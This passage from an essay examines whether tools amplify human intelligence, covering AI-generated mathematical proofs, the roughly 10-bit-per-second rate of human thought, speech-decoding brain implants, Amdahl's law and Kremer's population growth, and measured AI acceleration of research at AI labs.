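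On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, with versions in Lean. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the problem using two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. As the table grows, both become sums of an enormous number of products. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts that need only about *n*³ steps for a table with *n* rows. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that no fixed power of *n* steps is enough to compute it.

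Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3), or equivalently *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/3), up to a constant in the exponent. Ignoring the constant and using base-2 logarithms, the exponent (log *n*)^(1/3) is 2 for a table with 256 rows, 3 for one with 134 million, and 4 for one with 2⁶⁴. It rises extremely slowly but eventually passes every fixed number, which is all Valiant's conjecture requires. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number actually needed could still be far higher than the proof's lower bound.

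Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the two companies' proofs seem to use similar techniques and end with diagonalization, one of the field's oldest methods, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that mathematicians developed largely to attack such questions.

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture, and the new proofs raised it to 96%. He would not guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP itself was a day or a year away.

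### How long it takes to absorb a proof

One of OpenAI's October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. Thirteen days later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through the proof. It connected existing concepts in a way nobody had noticed, whereas they had expected any proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas came from Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, which must have helped them read the proof so quickly.

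Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes a proof about how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are not enough. OpenAI later ruled out five. Its AI proved that any colouring with five colours could be converted into one in which, roughly, the coloured regions have definite areas, and that no such five-colour colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied such colourings before, but had not used them to rule out all the others. The proof surprised Gasarch, who had assumed when he heard the result that the AI had searched for a bigger network.

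In 1976, Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer work through the cases. The AI did nearly the opposite, replacing a search through cases with an idea that takes a few lines to describe. A mathematician who understands the idea can try it on another problem without a computer.

The Riemann proof is much harder to absorb. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. A proof about idealized fluids came with a readable paper, a proof about more realistic fluids had a clear strategy but needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof came last. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct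 the proof's ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

AI may shorten that. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also made a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide in the style of traditional number theory. The second draft has 265 pages, but its central inequality still rests on thirteen assumptions that the guide doesn't prove. Fortnow, who found OpenAI's papers hard to read, asked Claude to rewrite one and got a clearer version.

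A readable version of a proof is useful for learning only if it gives the argument that the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's September Lean proof about fluids did not correspond to its written proof. The mismatch doesn't make the theorem any less true, but a student working through the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked each step.

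### More theorems or better mathematicians

The case for learning from AI proofs is strongest where experts have already read them. Those experts learned that familiar tools were enough for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and they learned a new way to attack colouring problems. People can also learn by improving what an AI has produced, because it is hard to simplify a proof without understanding it. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a fast method for finding the network of lowest total weight that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Aaronson, they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified and then simplified the argument.

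The case against rests partly on the amount of work. If each of the 372 problems took a group of experts two weeks, as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did, one group would need more than 14 years to get through them. Many groups can work at once, but only a few people may know enough to read a particular proof, and new proofs keep arriving.

Thurston had seen what can happen, even without computers, when proofs appear faster than other mathematicians can understand them. In the 1970s he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years most people had left the subject, and mathematicians were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained, but he had written up his results in a way that few people could learn from, and others saw little reason to compete with him. When he moved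 on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining how he thought about them, and many more people took part. His experience suggests that clear explanations can keep people in a field, but Thurston could also deliberately leave problems for others to solve, which an AI company has less reason to do.

It is also hard to tell whether mathematicians have become more able. Match records show how well Go players do unaided, but mathematicians may have had any amount of help with their published papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, and that the true share is probably much higher. Hexagon, a new preprint server, asks contributors how much of a paper they understand. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a hiring proposal by theoretical computer scientists. Candidates would submit at most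 three works from July 2026 onwards, and departments would test how thoroughly they understood them, perhaps in a talk at a blackboard. This would show how well candidates understand particular papers without AI, but not whether they could prove something new without it.

Tao wants mathematicians to use AI to improve human understanding rather than replace it. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), he invited readers to try this on a question in number theory. Such efforts have not yet produced results comparable to the Go records.

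Mathematicians can use a theorem to prove others even if no one understands it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Those consequences now hold, and mathematicians can use them without ever opening Alpöge's files. A proof in Lean can use any earlier theorem by name, as the proof about even numbers uses `Nat.mul_add`. Algebraic notation similarly lets people apply a rule without reviewing the reasons for it.

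It is less clear how much this growth depends on people. According to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge's expertise was necessary for the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, although Alpöge himself wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to an article that Torres summarizes. If finding proofs still requires guidance from an expert like Alpöge, mathematicians who understand more will also prove more. But if a single prompt is enough, the number of theorems can grow while the people who read them fall further behind.

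## Brain-computer interfaces and the speed of human input and output

AI now produces proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. Elon Musk thinks people have the same kind of trouble with computers in general, and he co-founded Neuralink partly to fix it. He wants a direct link between brain and computer so that people can keep up with AI. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying, "You just can't communicate through your fingers". Like Licklider, he calls the goal symbiosis, but Licklider expected to reach it with screens and keyboards.

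A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, without using muscles or senses. In 2017, Facebook announced a plan to let people type "directly from the brain". In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) says such plans assume that if an interface can carry a thousand times more data, people will be able to express and absorb far more. Jiang considers this a myth. Judging the assumption requires knowing how fast people exchange information without an implant.

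### Ten bits a second

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers are enough to pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰), which is why good players usually win at Twenty Questions.

If a typist pressed 26 letters and the space bar at random, each keystroke would carry about 4.75 bits. Real English is much more predictable, and each character adds only about one bit to what a reader could have guessed. An expert types 120 words a minute, so the rate is

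2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Expert typists evidently depend on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. Most people type more slowly than these experts. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister collected rates for many other activities:

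| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorizing a pack of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

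They summarize all this as about 10 bits a second, although the figures for reading and speaking are three or four times higher. Much of the difference comes from how researchers allow for predictability. The figure for speech comes from a study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, described in CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019). Ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud. The researchers counted syllables per second and calculated how hard each syllable was to predict from the one before. Syllables carried between 5 and 8 bits, and people spoke faster in the languages whose syllables carried less, so the rate was always roughly 39 bits a second.

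But a listener can also guess what is coming from the earlier words in the sentence, so each syllable carries less new information. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits a second at the level of words, which matches Zheng and Meister's figure for listening.

Reading is somewhat faster than listening to ordinary speech. Brysbaert combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is about 20 bits a second. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, people understand recordings well at up to 275 words a minute, and they listen most efficiently at a speed very close to their reading speed. Eyes and ears work quite differently, so the limit they share is probably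 in understanding language.

The senses take in far more than the 10 bits a second that a person uses. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, about a hundred million times as much. The ratio is smaller for the signal that the eye sends to the brain. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of 10 million bits a second for that signal, which is still a million times what a person uses.

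### Objections to the estimate

Zheng and Meister's best evidence that the figures reflect the speed of thought, rather than slow fingers and tongues, comes from the Rubik's cube. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in another 7.3. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 a second, while his hands had little to do. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister concludes that neither the fingers nor the voice is much of a bottleneck. Cherry was also planning and memorizing his solution during those 5.5 seconds, so the rate doesn't measure perception alone. But planning and memorizing happen in the brain, and a faster connection to a computer would not obviously speed them up.

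The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate omits the unconscious control of movement. According to Xie and Alanwar, the two consider this control to be most of a person's information processing. Someone who trips and recovers makes many fast adjustments without choosing any of them. Angle estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that body posture alone requires about 465 bits a second. This is a good objection to the claim that the whole brain works at 10 bits a second, but it does little to support Musk's case, because he wants to communicate ideas. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the argument for the estimate is "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

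Jiang points out that all these rates come from things people did with their bodies, so they leave open whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain. Zheng and Meister think the impression of such a stream is an illusion. They suggest that because a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, the person feels able to have them all. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't measure what happens inside the brain.

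The rates also count only the choices people make, not the thinking that goes into them. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys 5 bits by choosing one, whether the choice takes a second or half an hour. Ten bits a second is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking a brain does. A faster way to announce the move would barely help a player who needs half an hour to choose it.

### From electrodes to sentences

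Implants have made the most progress in restoring speech to people who have lost it. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University described a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. She could no longer speak intelligibly, but the part of her brain that controls the mouth and tongue was still active when she tried to speak.

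Surgeons placed small grids of electrodes a millimetre or two into her cortex. Each electrode picked up the electrical pulses of nearby neurons as she tried to say a sentence. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network used the pattern of pulses to estimate the probability that she was trying to say each of the 39 phonemes of English. She had trained the network by trying to say thousands of sentences that the researchers showed her.

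A language model then found the most likely words. Suppose a word ends in "-ear", and the network gives its first sound a 55% probability of being "b" and a 45% probability of being "p". Based on sound alone, "bear" is more likely. But if the sentence so far is "I ate a ripe", and the language model gives "pear" a hundred times the probability of "bear" as the next word, the combined odds are about 82 to 1 in favour of "pear". English is predictable enough to carry only one bit per character, so the brain signals need to supply only what the language model can't predict. The drawback is that someone who means an unusual word may get a common one instead.

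The woman reached 62 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary, but the system got 23.8% of her words wrong. In the same year Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco used electrodes on the brain surface of a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man with ALS whose implant made far fewer errors. They published a follow-up in 2025, after he had used the implant at home for nearly two years.

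| Study | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Card, 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Card, 2025 | 125,000 | 56 | under 1% |

The error rates come from tests in which people tried to produce sentences shown on a screen. The speeds in the last two rows come from the man's own conversations. He judged 92% of the sentences he produced at home to be at least mostly correct, and he kept a full-time job.

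More electrodes in the right place probably explain part of the improvement. Only 128 of Willett's electrodes were in an area with useful signals, compared with 256 in Card's study. Jiang argues more generally that a device may have to record a huge amount of neural activity to recover a few bits a second reliably. But the patients and software also differed between the two studies, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the electrodes.

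At 56 words a minute, the man conveys a little under 5 bits a second. He is slightly faster than the average typist and reaches about a third of the 160 words a minute recommended for narration. The gain is enormous for someone who could otherwise barely make himself understood, but it lasts only while the device is on.

Decoding thoughts before a person tries to speak might be faster, but the device then has to separate the thoughts the person wants to share from the rest. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying. With a large vocabulary, about a quarter of the words were wrong even for the best participant. To keep the device from picking up private thoughts, the researchers tested letting users switch it on by thinking of a password. Jiang expects this problem to grow as implants improve. A word that is active in the brain may be one of several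 candidates, or something the person is reading silently, so the user still has to choose and confirm, which better recording doesn't speed up.

### Implants and healthy people

Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, and the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the neck, uses it to move a cursor. The company said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Among its competitors, Synchron threads electrodes through a blood vessel to avoid opening the skull, and Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film on the surface of the brain. Paradromics, where Angle is chief executive, received permission in late 2025 to trial a speech implant.

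These companies are testing their devices on patients, since brain surgery is hard to justify for a healthy person who only wants to type faster. So there is no good evidence that an implant gives a healthy person an advantage. The closest comparison comes from Neuralink's own target-clicking game. The company reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits a second, while its engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. That is impressive for someone who can't use his hands, but few people who can use theirs would want an implant for that speed. The game calculates bits from the number of possible targets, so its scores aren't directly comparable with bit rates for typing.

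Devices that need no surgery do much worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested one and found that people pointed at 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with it, compared with about 5 to 6 with a mouse.

### Would a faster channel help one person?

Zheng and Meister predict that even with a perfect implant, Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, suspects that no neural engineering can get around the limit.

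The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, without the risk of surgery. The eye already delivers millions of bits a second, and a large region of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. Getting data into the brain is easy compared with extracting meaning from it.

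Everyday work suggests that typing speed is not the main thing holding people back. Someone who writes 1,000 words in a day at 51 words a minute spends 20 minutes typing, so even an instantaneous channel would save only those 20 minutes. Dictation software already lets people work at the speed of speech, three times as fast as average typing, yet many still prefer a keyboard. They may have other reasons, such as privacy in a shared office, but if slow typing were the main obstacle, one would expect them to put up with some inconvenience to triple their speed.

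The best argument for Musk's view is that speed can change what people attempt, as Engelbart argued with his pencil attached to a brick and Licklider noticed in his own choice of problems. If asking a computer a question took no more effort than wondering about the answer, people might ask hundreds more a day. That would be useful, but they would still have to understand the answers, and listeners can follow at most about 275 words a minute, less than twice the usual speed of a talk.

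### Writing to the brain

An implant could get around this limit on comprehension if it put knowledge directly into the brain, but nobody knows how to do that. The successes so far are in restoring senses. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve of the inner ear, have given hearing to more than a million people with no more than about two dozen electrodes each. Vision has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that everyone with a retinal implant was still legally blind and that the main companies had gone out of business. But in a 2025 trial of an implant called PRIMA, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before. PRIMA has only 378 pixels, though, and its users see in black and white.

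Researchers can also stimulate the cortex to produce a sense of touch. One paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant took about half as long to pick up and move objects when he could feel the arm's grip. The stimulation let him feel that the hand had touched something, which is far less than teaching him a skill.

Jiang argues that a skill like playing the piano could not be copied into the brain as a file. A pianist's brain activity is specific to that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing. If it were copied into another person's brain, it would send the wrong commands to the fingers, and that person would have to practise to correct them. Stimulation might make the practice more efficient. Jiang leaves open whether facts and concepts would be easier to write into the brain, so the argument doesn't rule out a device that teaches someone French vocabulary. Such a device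 would also be the first implant whose benefit lasted after its removal.

### Kasparov against the World

A faster channel might help groups more than individuals. In his reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky blamed slow speech for the World's loss to Kasparov. If he is right, connecting the World team's thousands of brains more closely could have made it a much stronger player, even if each brain still thought at its usual speed.

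The World's players had about a day for each move, which they chose by vote. Suppose a thousand of them each wrote 100 words of analysis. Each person would spend two minutes typing, but reading it all would take seven hours at 238 words a minute. Faster typing, by hand or by implant, would save almost no time. The hard part was finding the few good ideas among thousands of messages and getting the voters to follow them. Voting is also a crude way to combine opinions, because it counts a beginner's guess the same as a master's analysis. Better organization could have fixed some of these problems without connecting brains.

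To help as much as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, an implant would have to let one player use another's half-formed judgement of a position without either of them having to write or read it. Bostrom saw a basic obstacle to this, which is that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so a pattern of activity that means something in one brain is meaningless in another. People get around this by translating their thoughts into a shared language, but even then they can mean different things by the same word. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", although each person assumed that others shared theirs. Two brains connected from an early age might learn to interpret each other's signals directly, but nobody has tried this in humans, and it would be hard to justify.

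Xie and Alanwar distinguish two reasons why people communicate as they do. Minds have no shared memory, so they need a common code, and human thought is slow, so the code is slow too. Computer programs don't have to communicate with each other that slowly. Two copies of the same AI model also have less need for a common code, because they represent ideas in the same way and one could, in principle, use the other's internal states without translation. Yudkowsky's reading of the chess game is therefore more relevant to groups of AI systems than to people with implants.

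## What the cases share, and why the gains did not compound explosively

Side by side, the ten cases look like this:

| Case | Gain with the tool | Gain without the tool | Transfer | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Large | The skills a script exercises | Near | Real, over centuries |
| Learning to read | Large | Lasting, in handling speech sounds | Near | Indirect |
| Number words and notation | Large | Little | No sign of far transfer | Real, over centuries |
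| Mental abacus | Fast sums on beads | Moderate, in arithmetic | Little | None known |
| Cultural learning | Better tools in larger groups | Large, if Heyes is right | Broad, if Heyes is right | Real, over millennia |
| Schooling and rising IQ scores | No tool in the test | Large, on tests | Many tests, unclear beyond them | Levels off |
| Engelbart's computers | Clear but unmeasured | Untested | Untested | Too weak to pull ahead |
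| Calculators, search engines, chatbots, Go programs | Large | From a small loss to a clear gain | Untested | Little |
| Computer-assisted proof | Very large | Some understanding | Untested | Growing, partly without people |
| Brain implants | Large for patients | None | None known | None known |

With few exceptions, people gain a lot while they have the tool, but afterwards they keep at most the skill they practised. The broadest gains come from culture and schooling, which take years and exercise many abilities at once. When gains lead to further improvements, those improvements are mostly to the tools.

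### Why practice stays narrow

Psychologists have looked for far transfer for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved much less at judging larger areas or other shapes. Around 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase had a student, Steve Faloon, practise remembering strings of digits for more than 230 hours. His limit rose from 7 digits to 79. Faloon was a keen runner who learned to store digits as race times, so 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. His limit for letters was still about six.

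A 2008 study reported that practice on a working-memory task improved reasoning, which raised hopes of broader gains. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 publications on such training. They found that people got better at other working-memory tests, but when the comparison group also had something to practise, there was no convincing evidence of better reasoning, reading or arithmetic. Supporters cite a 2015 analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues, which found that one kind of training improved reasoning by 0.24 standard deviations. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme replied that this gain mostly disappears in studies where the comparison group also practises something. Such a group matters because people who know they are in training may simply try harder.

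Schooling raises scores on many tests, but it takes hundreds of hours a year and covers many subjects, and nobody has found a quicker way to get the same result.

An inventor must notice a problem, learn what others know about it, think of an answer and test it. Only a gain that transferred widely would speed up all of these steps, so narrower gains do less to help people invent further enhancements.

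### When only part of the work gets faster

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a job that they can share. His argument, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any work with several parts. If a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a tool makes 30% of research labour ten times faster. Of every 100 hours, 70 stay as they were and 30 shrink to 3. The work now takes 73 hours, so research as a whole goes only 1.37 times as fast.

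| Share of the work affected | If it becomes ten times faster | If it becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 2.17 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.26 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.17 times | 100 times |

If researchers use the time they saved to make the same tasks another ten times faster, they save only 2.7 more hours. The first improvement raised output by 37% and the second adds about 5% of the original level, so the feedback factor *k* is about 0.14. Yudkowsky's low estimate for Engelbart's tools rests on the same reasoning with a much smaller *p*.

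If this is the main reason there was no explosion, each new tool should bring a burst of progress that soon levels off, as the steps it did not speed up become the main source of delay. Progress should become explosive only when tools speed up nearly every step at once.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky objects that people deliberately get around bottlenecks. The world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing, and its continued growth means that every input it needed has either kept up or stopped being needed. This is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks stop progress altogether, but getting around one can take decades, so bottlenecks can still explain why growth was steady.

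### Each generation has to catch up

People also have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 paper, he found that the age at which American inventors got their first patent was rising by about 0.6 or 0.7 years per decade. Inventors were also becoming less likely to move between fields and were working in larger teams. Jones argued that as knowledge grows, people can study for longer or master a smaller part of it, and that inventors were doing both.

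Jones found a larger change among Nobel laureates and other great innovators. They typically began contributing at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end. For someone who stays productive until 60, the later start shortens a career from 37 years to 29, or by more than a fifth.

On this account, progress should need more and more researchers, especially in old fields. Chip-making fits this prediction. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But progress would also need more researchers if people had made the easiest discoveries first. Researchers' later starts may also partly reflect longer doctorates and a shortage of jobs.

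Better tools for learning can lighten the burden. Schoolchildren learn decimal fractions in weeks, although mathematicians took centuries to develop them. Jones's figures suggest that such shortcuts have not kept pace with new knowledge.

### The same brain throughout

None of the technologies changed the basic processes by which people learn. Faloon recalled 79 digits, and the Vadodara children calculated on an imagined abacus, by using ordinary memory in new ways. Even Heyes, who thinks culture builds new mental mechanisms, thinks it builds them from learning processes that other animals share.

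Yudkowsky explains why no one is born with redesigned mental machinery. Suppose a new mechanism needs ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand (½¹⁰) has all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts for what they do together. Complex machinery is therefore either nearly universal in a species or absent. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, had the same kind of brain as everyone else, so his limits are weak evidence of what a different design could do.

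This explanation predicts that training will keep producing narrow skills, and that changing the learning machinery itself would have much larger effects. The first prediction fits the research on transfer. Yudkowsky supports the second with evidence from human evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, yet they kept growing over the last few million years, so he infers that extra brain was becoming more valuable. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute much of that growth to social learning. If they are right, better brains and more knowledge each led to more of the other, and we can't tell from the fossil record what a better brain would have achieved alone.

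### Linear, exponential or faster still

The gains may have compounded too slowly for anyone to notice, but Chollet argues that progress is roughly linear, adding about the same amount in each period. For example, he says physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky replies that Chollet is wrong because world output has grown exponentially, doubling again and again. He largely agrees with Chollet about recent science, but blames bureaucracy.

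Chollet and Yudkowsky are measuring different things. Output can grow exponentially even as each new idea takes more work, as long as the number of researchers and machines also grows. Bloom's figures for chips show that combination. They also suggest that *k* would be below 1 in a loop that relied on better ideas alone, without a growing workforce.

Over longer periods, growth looks faster than exponential. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used estimates of world population going back a million years. Before modern times, he argued, better technology mostly meant more people rather than richer ones, so population is a rough measure of technology. His figures imply these doubling times:

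| Period | World population | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 125,000 to 4 million | 200,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1800 | 170 million to 900 million | 750 years |
| 1800 to 1960 | 900 million to 3 billion | 90 years |

Kremer's explanation is a feedback loop. Each person has a small chance of having an idea that everyone can use, so a larger population has more ideas, which let it grow faster. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated by about 10,000 BC. By 1500 the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size.

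If the population growth rate keeps rising in proportion to population, the population becomes infinite on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960 and got Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, because people had fewer children as they grew richer, and more ideas no longer led to more people.

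Critics doubt that the curve was ever so smooth. Estimates of ancient populations are largely guesses. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that they can't be used to tell whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps, such as the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The jumps are closer to Hanson's view. Kremer's own series is uneven, with population more than tripling in the thousand years before AD 1 but growing by only about half in the thousand years after. Population figures also can't show how much of the growth came from writing or arithmetic, and how much from crops and animals.

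If Kremer is right, growth should look almost flat within one lifetime but accelerate over thousands of years, until some part of the loop breaks. History would then be poor support for Chollet, because civilization's self-improvement did speed up, though each round took centuries. If growth came in jumps instead, a sceptic can say that the loop usually levelled off, but would have to explain what caused the jumps.

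### More ideas than scientists can test

AI has made some parts of research much faster within a few years, so researchers can now see whether the slower parts limit the overall pace, as Amdahl's law predicts. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that would raise output by about 18% if the other parts of research kept up.

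Saving time on one stage of research often doesn't speed up the whole process. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. These figures are self-reported, and the survey recruited through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI.

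Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomized trial. Researchers gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code. After six months, these scientists had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, and 35% of the control group used AI for analysis anyway, compared with 42% of those with free access. The trial may therefore have missed a real gain in finished work.

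Reading and checking papers has not sped up as much as writing them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. The September 2026 submissions created almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two new papers a month as a temporary measure.

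Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, complains that "human bandwidth" now determines how much science enters the record. The limit has not yet stopped submissions from rising. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. But moderators' time is clearly scarce, and more papers help the next researcher only if someone can pick out the good ones.

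How far AI could speed up research depends on how much of the work is physical. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with Claude and includes scenarios for faster research. According to a Korean summary by PyTorchKR (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI, and would rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI did everything except the physical steps. The scenarios rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold ceiling would mean that only about 6% of the work was left for people.

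### AI that writes the code for AI

Feedback seems most likely to escape these limits at AI companies. AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and the code helps to build better AI systems. Developers can copy a trained model along with everything it has learned, so a new copy does not need thirty years to catch up. They can also change how the next model learns, which nobody can do for a child. But Amdahl's law still applies as long as people or slow experiments do part of the work.

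Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code is as good as before, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this figure that coding tools alone have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Readers of Kwa's post objected that if other tasks take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs the usual amount of that other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that coding used to fill at least seven eighths of the time, or that people now write code they would once have skipped. One reader suggested that people may be testing more ideas while finding good ones no more often.

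Progress in the models themselves is a better measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument that AI caused the speedup.

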